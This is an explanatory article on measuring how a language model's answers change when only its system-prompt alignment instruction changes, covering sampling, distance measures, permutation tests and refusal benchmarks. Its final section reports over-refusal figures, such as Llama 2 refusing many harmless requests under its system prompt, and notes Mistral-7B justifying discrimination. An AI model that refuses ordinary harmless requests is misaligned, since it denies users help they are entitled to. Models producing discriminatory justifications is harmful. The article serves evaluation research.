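# Measuring how a language model's behaviour changes when only its alignment instruction changes

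## What is held fixed, what is changed and what is compared

The same large language model can behave quite differently from one product to the next, partly because the company running the product places a block of text before every conversation. That block often contains an alignment instruction, which sets out how the model should behave, such as what to refuse, which values to hold and what tone to take. To measure the instruction's effect, a tester gives the model the same request under two different instructions and compares the answers. The comparison is difficult because a model seldom writes the same answer twice, even when nothing has changed, and because two answers may differ in wording while agreeing in substance, or the reverse.

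### How a chat model receives an instruction and a request

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* explains that every language model, whether or not it is trained for chat, continues a sequence of tokens. An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role, and code called a chat template joins them into one sequence. The model answers by extending that sequence token by token. The system prompt usually comes first. According to an older Hugging Face guide, *Templates for Chat Models*, it holds directives about how the model should behave in the rest of the chat. The request, which is the user's question or task, comes after it.

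The instruction and the request are part of the same string. The model has no separate channel for rules, and any extra weight a system prompt has comes from training. Because the instruction is part of the text that the model continues, it can change the answer to a request it never mentions.

The layout varies between models. XTuner's *Chat Template Description* explains that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS has a "developer" role beside the system role, and that its system message carries settings such as reasoning intensity and the knowledge cutoff date. NVIDIA's *Data Format* mentions that a template can also add task-specific text, so the model may read something before the request even when the system slot is empty. A careful tester therefore inspects the final sequence as well as the list of messages.

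### Sampling and temperature

At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how even the draw is:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose a model can open its answer with only two words, "Sorry", with a score of 2, or "Sure", with a score of 1. The answer opens with "Sorry" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and about 97% at 0.3. At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Since each later token depends on the earlier ones, a different first word can turn a refusal into a full answer. A model's response distribution is the range of answers it gives to one input, with their probabilities, and any single answer is one draw from that distribution.

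Some variation remains even at temperature 0, which should in theory remove it. An older API page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned that results would not be fully deterministic at this setting. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that a server handles many users' requests in batches, that the batch size changes with the load, and that the output changes with the batch size.

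The remaining variation is large enough to matter for refusals. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with no system prompt, using five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random draw) at each of four temperatures. A language model acting as judge labelled each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of the requests received more than one label across the five runs at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. Some of this variation came from the judge, which gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 had written five identical answers at temperature 0.

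Testers cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 can fail with an error if it sets one. The routing service OpenRouter ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7. This is worse for an experiment, because a tester who asks for temperature 0 may not notice that the setting had no effect. Using the default does not make two studies comparable either, because defaults differ. Cohere documents a default of 0.3, while Anthropic's older page gave 1.0.

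### The paired design

The standard experiment gives the same model each request in a list $x_1, \dots, x_N$, with identical wording, several times under each of four conditions: no instruction, instruction A, instruction B, and a placebo instruction that matches the tested one in length and form but lacks the content being tested. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) state the principle for prompts in general in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*. They hold the model's parameters, the input, the decoding procedure and the output format fixed and vary only the natural-language prompt, so that a systematic change in behaviour can only come from the prompt.

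Pairing matters because requests vary widely in how likely a model is to refuse them. If A and B received different requests, the differences between those requests would affect the result. Giving both the same requests lets the tester compare A and B on each one and see where the model's behaviour changed, which two averages cannot show.

Comparing A with no instruction measures the whole effect of adding the text, including the effect of having any system prompt at all. Comparing A with the placebo removes the part of that effect that any text of the same length and form would have produced. However, a good placebo is hard to write, and testing a single wording of A cannot separate the effect of its meaning from the effect of its phrasing. Comparing A with B measures the change users experience when a company replaces one system prompt with another.

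Keeping everything except the alignment instruction fixed takes some care with current commercial models. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes several features that can distort a comparison. The "effort" setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, defaults to medium, whereas the preceding model defaulted to high, so a tester who reruns an old comparison should set it explicitly. The API also checks whether the system prompt has changed since the model produced its earlier reasoning, and editing the prompt mid-conversation may cause an error, so each condition is best run in a fresh conversation. Safety classifiers separate from the alignment instruction can also decline a request, which the API marks with the stop reason "refusal". A tester who counts these cases together with refusals written by the model may attribute a classifier's effect to the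 instruction.

### From answers to a distance

Write $q_A(\cdot \mid x)$ for the response distribution to request $x$ under instruction A, and $q_B(\cdot \mid x)$ for the one under B. In plain words, a distance between them is a number that is zero when the model gives every answer equally often under both instructions, and that grows as the frequencies move apart. One standard choice is total variation, which Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, define in two equivalent forms:

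$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_{S} |P(S) - Q(S)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_r |P(r) - Q(r)|$$

Here $S$ runs over all sets of possible answers and $r$ over single answers. The first form gives the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set. The second adds up the absolute differences in probability for each answer, then halves the sum because any probability that some answers gain is lost by others and so is counted twice.

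This distance is useless in practice when applied to raw text. Almost every long answer is unique, so twenty answers under A and twenty under B will usually have none in common, and the estimated distance will be 1, the maximum. The same would happen with two batches of twenty answers under A. Every workable measure therefore first reduces each answer to something simpler: a label such as refused or answered, a position on a scale, or a numerical representation of its text.

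With two labels, total variation is the difference between two refusal probabilities. If the model refuses a request 90% of the time under A and 60% under B, the distance is 0.3. With three labels, the distance can depend on whether the tester merges any of them. If the shares of refusal, partial help and compliance are 70, 20 and 10% under A and 50, 40 and 10% under B, the distance is 0.2. It stays at 0.2 if partial help counts as compliance, but falls to zero if partial help counts as refusal, since the refusal share is then 90% under both instructions. The choice also matters in Larsen's data. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label somewhere in the twenty runs under the three-way scheme, 17.8% when partial help counted as compliance and 11.4% when it counted as refusal. Merging labels can lower total variation but never raise it. A true difference in label shares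 therefore implies a difference in the underlying answers, but the answers can also differ when the label shares are equal.

When answers lie on an ordered scale, the measure of change should reflect how far the answers move. Total variation does not, because it is 1 whether every answer to a political question moves from "strongly agree" to "agree" or from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the answers in one distribution to obtain the other, so on a five-point scale it is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

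To compare whole texts, researchers usually convert each one to an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate encoder model computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Comparing the strings themselves can miss similarities in meaning. As Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM DNA*, "holiday" and "vacation" mean nearly the same thing but share almost nothing as sequences of characters.

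### Zero distance between different texts

Qiao and colleagues used embeddings to compare 32 models on 10,000 prompts, with one answer per model and prompt. Their simplest measure carries over directly if one model under two instructions takes the place of two models. With $e_A(x_i)$ for the embedding of the answer to request $x_i$ under A, it reads

$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert e_A(x_i) - e_B(x_i) \rVert_2$$

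They prove that this mean per-prompt distance is a pseudometric. It is never negative, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, so going from A to B through a third instruction is never shorter than going directly. Euclidean distance has these properties for each prompt, and averaging preserves them. Unlike a full metric, a pseudometric can be zero between two different things. $D(A,B)$ is zero exactly when the two embeddings coincide on every request in the list, which can happen even when the texts differ. The main encoder in the study read at most 1,024 tokens of each answer, so two answers that differ only after that point, for example because one ends with a warning, would receive the same embedding.

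The same is true of labels. A curt refusal and a long apologetic one both count as "refused", so a tester who uses only that label will find no distance between an instruction to refuse politely and one to refuse bluntly. A distance of zero always means that this reduction can't register any difference between the instructions on these requests.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the tester draws one answer under A and one under B, the expected distance between their embeddings is positive even when the two response distributions are identical, because two draws from one distribution rarely coincide. Qiao and colleagues make the size of this contribution explicit. Let $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ be the embeddings of the two answers, drawn independently, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ the average embeddings under each instruction, and $\omega_A$ and $\omega_B$ the average distance of a single answer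 from its own mean. For one request,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Z_A - Z_B\rVert \le \omega_A + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B\rVert + \omega_B$$

Only the middle term concerns a difference between the instructions, while the outer terms are run-to-run variation. Comparing the two averages directly avoids the outer terms, but it can miss differences between distributions that have the same average. For example, a model that argues for a proposal half the time and against it half the time may have much the same mean as a model that always stays neutral.

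### Net and gross change

A summary can fail to show a real change. For example, a tester gives a model the same 200 requests under instruction A and under instruction B, collects one answer per request under each instruction, and counts the refusals.

| | Refused under B | Answered under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused under A** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **Answered under A** | 20 | 120 | 140 |
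| **Total** | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The model refuses 60 of 200 requests under each instruction, a rate of 30%. The net change is therefore zero, and so is the total variation between the two pooled sets of labels. However, the model refused 40 requests under one instruction and answered them under the other, so the gross change is 20%. If each label were certain to recur, the average of the request-by-request total variation would also be 0.2. The pooled result is zero because it averages over requests before comparing the instructions, which cancels out the 20 switches in each direction. With both refusal rates at 30%, the gross change could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

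The same table could come from a model on which A and B have exactly the same effect. Suppose the model always refuses 20 of the requests, never refuses 100, and refuses each of the remaining 80 half the time. With one answer per request under each instruction, those 80 would split, on average, into 20 refused both times, 20 refused only under A, 20 refused only under B and 20 answered both times. Adding the fixed cases gives the table's counts of 40, 20, 20 and 120. Determining whether the instructions' effects differ requires repeated answers to each request under each instruction, and a statistical test of whether the switches exceed what chance would produce.

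### Distance and adherence

Distance measures how much behaviour changed, and adherence measures whether it changed as instructed. A large value of one does not imply a large value of the other.

Kim and colleagues took two measurements on a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or leaves the matter open ("neutral"). They used a neutral prompt and three others that each emphasised one of these labels. "Frame sensitivity" is the share of sentence pairs that received different labels under at least two of the four prompts. "Bias shift" is the change, relative to the neutral prompt, in how often the model chose the emphasised label. Mistral-7B had a frame sensitivity of 35%. The contradiction prompt raised the share of "contradiction" answers by 10.4 percentage points and the uncertainty prompt raised "neutral"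 answers by 23.6, but the entailment prompt lowered "entailment" answers by 4.6. Bias shift is a net figure, so it can hide changes that cancel out, as the refusal table showed. The study also used hand-written prompts on only three small models, and Kim and colleagues concede that separating the effect of a prompt's meaning from that of its wording would require families of paraphrases.

Higher adherence also does not necessarily mean better answers. For SmolLM2, the smallest of the three models, the entailment prompt raised the share of "entailment" answers by 23.8 points, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 37.8%.

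Two numbers describe the contrast when positions lie on a scale. Displacement is the distance between the model's position under an instruction and its position without one. Proximity is the distance between the model's position under the instruction and the target position given in the instruction, so a smaller value is better. Suppose a model is at 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 without an instruction, and moves to 9 when the instruction sets a target of 6. Its displacement is large, at 5, but its proximity is 3. If it had ignored the instruction and stayed at 4, its proximity would have been 2.

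The most useful measure depends on who is using it. A developer who trains a model to follow instructions mainly needs to measure adherence, but also needs to measure distance on requests the instruction does not cover, where any change is a side effect. An operator, a company that runs someone else's model under its own system prompt, needs to check gross change first before a new prompt goes live. In the table above, the overall refusal rate stays the same even though the model treats one request in five differently. Auditors often work outside the company and may not know what the instruction says. In that case they cannot score adherence, but they can still measure the distance between the system's behaviour on two dates.

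## A statistical test for whether an instruction changed the answers

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a tester who claims that an instruction changed them has to show that the answers with and without it differ more than two sets generated under identical conditions would. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) turns this comparison into a significance test called distribution-based perturbation analysis. A perturbation is any change to the input or the system, such as a new sentence in front of the question. The test requires only repeated sampling and an embedding model, so an outside auditor can run it on a commercial chatbot.

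### The four steps

The starting point is a null hypothesis, the assumption that the instruction has no effect and the response distribution is the same with it and without it. The tester draws $k$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ without the instruction and $k$ answers $y'_1, \dots, y'_k$ with it. The tester then converts each answer $y$ to its embedding $e(y)$ and computes the cosine similarity of pairs of answers:

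$$s(y_i, y_j) = \frac{\langle e(y_i), e(y_j)\rangle}{\lVert e(y_i)\rVert\,\lVert e(y_j)\rVert}$$

This is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. The similarities form two collections:

$$P_0 = \{s(y_i, y_j) : i < j\}, \qquad P_1 = \{s(y_i, y'_j) : 1 \le i, j \le k\}$$

$P_0$ contains the comparisons between pairs of answers written without the instruction, so it reflects run-to-run variation. $P_1$ contains the comparisons between each of those answers and each answer written with the instruction. With 20 answers per condition, $P_0$ has 190 values and $P_1$ has 400. If the instruction has no effect, the two collections should differ only by chance.

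Rauba and colleagues measure how unlike they are with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Writing $M$ for the average of the two distributions,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P_0, P_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, M), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{M(v)}$$

If a coin toss decides which collection a similarity is drawn from, the divergence is the average amount of information that the value gives about which collection it came from. With logarithms to base 2, it is measured in bits and ranges from 0 for identical collections to 1 for collections with no values in common. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses natural logarithms, which make the maximum $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so a reader has to check the base before comparing figures from two studies. Comparing each collection with the average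 $M$ keeps the result finite, whereas $\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_1)$ can grow without limit if a value is common in one collection and almost absent from the other. Cosine similarities rarely repeat exactly, so the tester has to group them into intervals first. Otherwise the collections would share almost no values and the divergence would almost always be near its maximum.

The last step is a permutation test. The tester pools the $2k$ answers, shuffles them, deals them into two new sets of $k$, and recomputes both collections and the divergence. After $B$ shuffles, of which $C$ gave a divergence at least as large as the original one, the p-value is

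$$\hat p = \frac{1 + C}{1 + B}$$

The p-value estimates how often a divergence this large would arise if the instruction had no effect. The added 1 counts the original arrangement as one of the possible ones, so the p-value is never zero, and the smallest value 999 shuffles can give is 0.001. Shuffling also takes little compute, because it reuses answers the tester has already collected.

### Why the test shuffles answers and not similarities

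The shuffle relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the answers is equally probable. This holds if the instruction has no effect, because all $2k$ answers then come from one distribution. The similarities are not exchangeable, because each answer contributes to many of them. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), an earlier version of the work, permuted the similarities. The 2025 version corrects this.

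Shuffling individual similarities instead of whole answers can make a single odd answer look like a significant effect. Suppose each condition has 20 answers, and all 40 are nearly identical except one, which happens to be in the set without the instruction. That answer produces 19 low similarities among the 190 in $P_0$, or 10%, and 20 among the 400 in $P_1$, or 5%. A tester who shuffled the 590 similarities as if they were independent would see a difference this large only about 3% of the time, and would report a significant effect. Shuffling whole answers returns the odd one to its original set half the time, which gives exactly the same difference, so the p-value is at least one half.

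### The persona study

Rauba and colleagues put a healthcare question to nine models, then repeated it with a role in front, such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical roles to change the answers little, and expected a clear change from a comedian, a robot from the future, a child and a reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence for four of the models. One asterisk means p < 0.05, two mean p < 0.01 and three mean p < 0.001.

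| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.41** |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24* |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.30* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Comedian | 0.32*** | 0.24 | 0.36*** | 0.23 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26* | 0.31** | 0.18 |
| NeurIPS reviewer | 0.28** | 0.28* | 0.30** | 0.19 |
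| Child | 0.27 | 0.33** | 0.19 | 0.14 |

In the two larger models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight medical results was significant, but five of the eight non-medical results were. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the larger models respond to roles largely as expected, while the seven smaller models show no such pattern. Their claim about the smaller models is too broad, because Llama-3.1-8B fits the expectation as well as GPT-3.5 does. Gemma-2-9B shows the opposite pattern, with significant results for three medical roles and no non-medical ones. Across the seven smaller models, 7 of 28 medical results and 6 of 28 non-medical results were significant.

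A role is simpler than an instruction about what to refuse, but the procedure is the same for any text placed before a request. A bigger reservation is that all nine models predate 2025. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) includes the test as an option for checking changes formally. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) is a more closely related study, on frontier models. It measures how a model's choice among four options shifts between answering alone and answering in a group, using total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence in bits. Its permutation test shuffles the labels "alone" and "group" 20,000 times. With only four possible answers, it needs no embeddings, and the divergence compares the answer shares directly instead of two collections of similarities.

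### Why 0.22 can mean no detectable change

GPT-4's divergence of 0.22 for "Act as a doctor" may reflect no effect at all, even though it looks moderate on a scale from 0 to 1. Like the distance between two single embeddings, the divergence tends to be positive even when the instruction does nothing, because chance differences between $P_0$ and $P_1$ can only raise it above zero.

The shuffles show how large the divergence can be by chance alone. If most of them gave a divergence between 0.15 and 0.27, with a median of 0.21, then a result of 0.22 would be ordinary for an instruction that had no effect. It would exceed the median by only 0.01, while the comedian's 0.32 would exceed it by 0.11. Rauba and colleagues treat the raw divergence as the effect size, but readers would learn more if the shuffled median appeared beside it, especially because this baseline varies between models and experiments.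 For example, "Act as a child" gave 0.27 in GPT-4 and was not significant, while the robot instruction gave 0.26 in GPT-3.5 and was significant.

Some effect sizes have a more natural scale. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) measures the share of variation in output similarity that the identity of the system prompt explains. The average was 24.4%, but the share was only 1.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where most prompts lead to the same answer, and 42.9% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems that a model can work through in many styles. An instruction's effect size is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports which requests produced it.

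### When the answer is either a refusal or not

If the only question is whether the model refused, labels can replace embeddings and the whole comparison reduces to a few lines of algebra. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of refusal under instructions A and B, and say that two answers disagree if one is a refusal and the other is not. An answer under A and an answer under B disagree with probability

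$$p_A(1-p_B) + (1-p_A)p_B = p_A + p_B - 2p_Ap_B$$

Two answers under A disagree with probability $2p_A(1-p_A)$, and two under B with probability $2p_B(1-p_B)$. The average of these is $p_A + p_B - p_A^2 - p_B^2$. Subtracting it from the disagreement across instructions leaves

$$p_A^2 - 2p_Ap_B + p_B^2 = (p_A - p_B)^2$$

If a model refuses with probability 0.9 under instruction A and 0.2 under instruction B, an answer from A and an answer from B disagree with probability 0.74. This includes disagreement that the model would show without any change of instruction, so we subtract the average disagreement between two answers given under the same instruction. That disagreement is 0.18 for A and 0.32 for B, which averages 0.25 and leaves 0.49, the square of the 0.7 difference in refusal probability. If both probabilities were 0.5, answers would disagree half the time both across and within instructions,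 and the result would correctly be zero. Because the difference is squared, a ten-point difference in refusal rates gives only 0.01, so it helps to take the square root before reporting.

The same subtraction works for embeddings. If $X$ and $X'$ are the embeddings of two independent answers under A, and $Y$ and $Y'$ those of two under B, the energy distance is

$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X - X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y - Y'\rVert$$

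Replacing the distance by 0 for matching labels and 1 for different ones gives $2(p_A - p_B)^2$, or 0.98 in the example. The maximum mean discrepancy starts from a kernel $\kappa$, a function that gives a higher score to more similar answers, so the signs are reversed:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(X, X') + \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(Y, Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(X, Y)$$

With a kernel of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, this squared discrepancy is again $2(p_A - p_B)^2$. For any number of labels, it is the sum of the squared differences between each label's shares in the two sets of answers, the form that *AgentProv* (2026) applies to the tool choices of AI agents. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) explains that every squared discrepancy of this kind is, up to a constant factor, an energy distance for some choice of distance. Neither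 measure has a built-in threshold for what counts as large. *PTED* (2026), a general test for comparing two samples, also relies on shuffling because the energy distance "lacks a reference scale".

The algebra exposes a blind spot in distribution-based perturbation analysis. $P_0$ contains only pairs from the original condition, and the test never compares the answers under the new instruction with one another. For refusals, the disagreement across conditions minus the disagreement within A alone is

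$$(p_B - p_A)(1 - 2p_A)$$

This is zero when $p_A$ is one half, whatever the value of $p_B$. Consider a model that refuses a request half the time without an instruction and every time with it. Two answers will disagree half the time, whether they come from different conditions or both come from the condition without the instruction. $P_0$ and $P_1$ then differ only by chance, so the test is likely to miss a change of 50 percentage points. Using the condition with the instruction as the baseline would reveal the change, because those answers never disagree with each other. The procedure therefore depends on which condition is the baseline, even though the Jensen-Shannon divergence it uses is symmetric, as Rauba and colleagues stress.

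A tester can avoid the problem by using the energy distance, which includes both within-condition terms. The same team switched to it in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), a study of which words of a prompt matter most. They chose it partly because it works directly on pairs of answers without estimating a distribution first. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) also uses a two-sided baseline. It studies health answers from GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 under different modes of access, and compares the overlap between two modes with the average of the overlaps within each.

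### Changes that should and should not alter the answer

A significant result shows that the answers changed, but not whether the change is a fault. To judge that, Rauba and colleagues decide in advance which changes to the input should leave the answer alone (control changes) and which should alter it (target changes). They asked models for advice on a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease under the guidelines of NICE, the British body that issues clinical guidance. The control changes included changing the patient's name, and the target changes included altering the cholesterol or diabetes entry so that the patient moved into another risk group.

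The false positive rate is then the share of control changes whose p-value is below the threshold $\alpha$, and the true positive rate is the same share for target changes. Raising $\alpha$ increases both. Phi-3 had the highest true positive rate when the false positive rate was limited to 1%, and Mistral-7B had the highest when the limit was 5%.

The term "false positive" can mislead here, because the measured rate combines the test's own false alarms with cases where the model really does give different advice when the patient's name changes. In those cases the significant result is correct, and the error is in the model's behaviour. The same ambiguity affects the 2024 version, in which paraphrases that kept a question's meaning gave significant results 5% of the time for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4 and 45% for the weakest model. Since that version permuted similarities, some of these results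 may also come from the faulty shuffle, so the figures are not a reliable ranking of the models.

With enough answers, even a trivial control change becomes statistically significant. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, then repeated the question with his initials written "R.A.". Across 168,700 answers to each version, the share of "yes" rose from 0.870 to 0.948, with a p-value close to zero. The null hypothesis of identical distributions was false, but only because of a punctuation change that no user would care about.

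Acharyya and colleagues respond by widening the null hypothesis. They estimate the rate of "yes" for $m$ harmless rewordings, $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_m$, and for the new query, $\hat p'$, and report a change only if the new rate lies far from all of them:

$$T = \min_{j} |\hat p_j - \hat p'| > \varepsilon$$

In their experiment, this greatly reduced the unwanted rejections for "R.A.", and the test could still detect a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist". The smallest number of answers that guaranteed a false alarm rate below 10% was two million, which is affordable for a small open model but hardly for a frontier model behind a paid interface.

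*Compared to What?* (2026) replicated a published experiment on demographic bias and found five significant effects, but changes that preserved the meaning produced matching effects for four of them. To address this problem, *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) recommends using several equivalent wordings of each message and a permutation test that takes them into account.

### Testing many instructions at once

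At a threshold of $\alpha = 0.05$, a test detects a change in 5% of the cases where there is none. Over $m$ independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - (1-\alpha)^m$. This chance is 34% for the eight roles tried on one model and about 97% for all 72 results in the persona study. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below $\alpha$.

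The asterisks in the table use uncorrected thresholds. With eight tests per model, the corrected threshold is 0.00625. Of the five significant non-medical results in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, only GPT-4's comedian result certainly meets it. GPT-3.5's robot and reviewer results do not, because their p-values are between 0.01 and 0.05. The p-values for GPT-4's reviewer and GPT-3.5's child are between 0.001 and 0.01, so they could be above or below the threshold. The study still has 18 significant results, far more than the three or four expected by chance.

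A stricter threshold makes real changes harder to find, unless the tester collects more answers. Under a normal approximation, Rauba and colleagues give the required number as

$$k \propto \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/(2m)} + z_{1-\beta}}{\omega}\right)^2$$

where $\omega$ is the effect to detect, $\beta$ the accepted chance of missing it, and $z_q$ the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$. For an 80% chance of detection, going from one test to eight raises $k$ by about 60%. The number of shuffles must rise too, since 72 tests require p-values below 0.0007 and hence more than 1,400 shuffles. The Asch conformity study applies Holm's correction to one of its tests. This holds the smallest p-value to $\alpha/m$, the next to $\alpha/(m-1)$ and so on, which gives the same protection while missing fewer real changes.

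### Embedding models, small samples and long inputs

The choice of embedding model can reverse the persona study's main finding. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, no medical role had a significant effect on GPT-3.5's answers. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other embedding models, Jasper, Stella and Kalm, all eight roles had significant effects with each model. "Act as a doctor" gave divergences of 0.03 to 0.07, well below the 0.21 that was not significant with ada-002. The comedian and the child still had the largest effects with all three models. The robot's effect was significant with ada-002, but with Jasper and Stella it was smaller than the doctor's.

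These results suggest that the medical roles did change the answers slightly and that the ada-002 embeddings did not reveal the change. The expectation that a doctor's role should make no difference is best read as an expectation that the difference will be small. Rankings seem less sensitive to the choice of embedding model. When Qiao and colleagues re-encoded the answers of their 32 models with three further embedding models, the order of the distances between pairs of models stayed much the same, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93. An embedding model may therefore rank large differences reliably but be unreliable for determining whether a small one exists.

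The measure of divergence matters just as much. In a comparison of six measures, all eight roles were significant under the energy distance, but only two, the reviewer and the child, were significant under the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The energy distance also separated the roles more clearly. Computed from cosine similarity, it was 0.01 for the doctor and 0.14 for the child, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.20 and 0.31. Rauba and colleagues describe the significance decisions as comparatively consistent across measures, which is hard to reconcile with a range of two to eight significant roles. A tester should choose both the embedding model and the measure before looking at any results.

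Small samples limit every version of the test. With three answers per condition, there are only 20 ways to divide the six answers, so the p-value can never fall below 0.05. *Challenges of Auditing* has just three runs per condition and tests significance across questions instead. When the outcome is whether the model refuses, a permutation test is equivalent to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions. If a model refuses 27 of 30 times under one instruction and 21 of 30 under another, the p-value is about 0.10, so the test does not detect a fall from 90% to 70%. The same rates over 100 answers each give a p-value below 0.001. Thirty runs is a realistic number for current models. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), each model answered each of 15 questions about the H5N1 bird flu virus 30 times at temperature 1. The persona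 study does not report how many answers it drew, so readers cannot tell how large an effect its non-significant results could have missed.

Long inputs seem to make changes harder to detect. Rauba and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 100 to 900 tokens and found no significant result for any role at 800 or 900. The decline was not smooth, since five roles were significant at 600 tokens, three of them medical. Rauba and colleagues suggest that longer contexts make a model's answers more consistent and less distinctive, but more varied answers or too few samples could also explain a loss of significance. When an alignment instruction makes up only a few lines of a long system prompt, a non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the instruction has no effect, unless the tester also shows that the test could have detected a change large enough to matter.

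## Refusing or answering under different safety instructions

Most safety instructions concern whether to answer a request or refuse it. Refusing more often makes a model safer if the requests are harmful, such as asking how to poison a neighbour, but only makes it less useful if they are harmless, such as asking how to gut a fish. Harmful and harmless requests therefore need separate refusal rates.

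### Adding or removing a general safety instruction

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), an early test set, shows the trade-off between refusing harmful questions and answering harmless ones. It contains 250 harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 harmful counterparts, such as how to kill a person. The team put all 450 to Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, with and without its original system prompt, and to the much smaller Mistral-7B, with and without a "guardrail" prompt. Three of the researchers labelled the answers by hand as full refusal, partial refusal or full compliance. A partial refusal combines refusal and compliance, for example by scolding the user and then answering.

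| | Llama 2, no system prompt | Llama 2, system prompt | Mistral-7B, no system prompt | Mistral-7B, guardrail prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, full refusal | 14% | 38% | 0.8% | 9.6% |
| Harmless, partial refusal | 15.6% | 21.6% | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| Harmful, full refusal | 97.5% | 99.5% | 23.5% | 87.5% |
| Harmful, partial refusal | 2.5% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 9% |

With its system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 60 more harmless requests (95 instead of 35) but only four more harmful ones (199 instead of 195). Mistral-7B had a much better balance, with 128 more full refusals of harmful requests and 22 more of harmless ones. Most of this contrast arose because Llama 2 refused almost every harmful request without any instruction, so extra caution could affect little besides its answers to harmless ones. Meta later removed the system prompt, partly because of an earlier version of these results.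 Even with its guardrail prompt, Mistral-7B still justified discrimination against disabled people, though it declined to justify discrimination against Romani people.

Later test sets are larger. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes OR-Bench as extending the XSTest approach to 80,000 requests in ten categories. A student experiment for Harvard's AI safety course CS 2881r used OR-Bench to test whether a system prompt can replace safety training. It compared two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, which has had little safety training, and RealSafe-R1-8B, which has had a lot. Each model responded to 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests under eight conditions: no system prompt, each of three texts alone (a few sentences, eight principles, and thirty lines of rules), and every combination of those texts.

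Every text greatly increased the DeepSeek model's refusals of harmful requests, in the best cases to within 5% of the RealSafe model's rate. The RealSafe model also refused 98% to 100% of the hardest harmless requests, about twice the rate of the DeepSeek model with a suitable prompt. This is only weak evidence that prompting works better than safety training, because the two models also have different base models, Qwen and Llama. In addition, there were only three runs, and the refusal rates for harmless requests varied widely. The shortest text caused the most needless refusals in the DeepSeek model, but not in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

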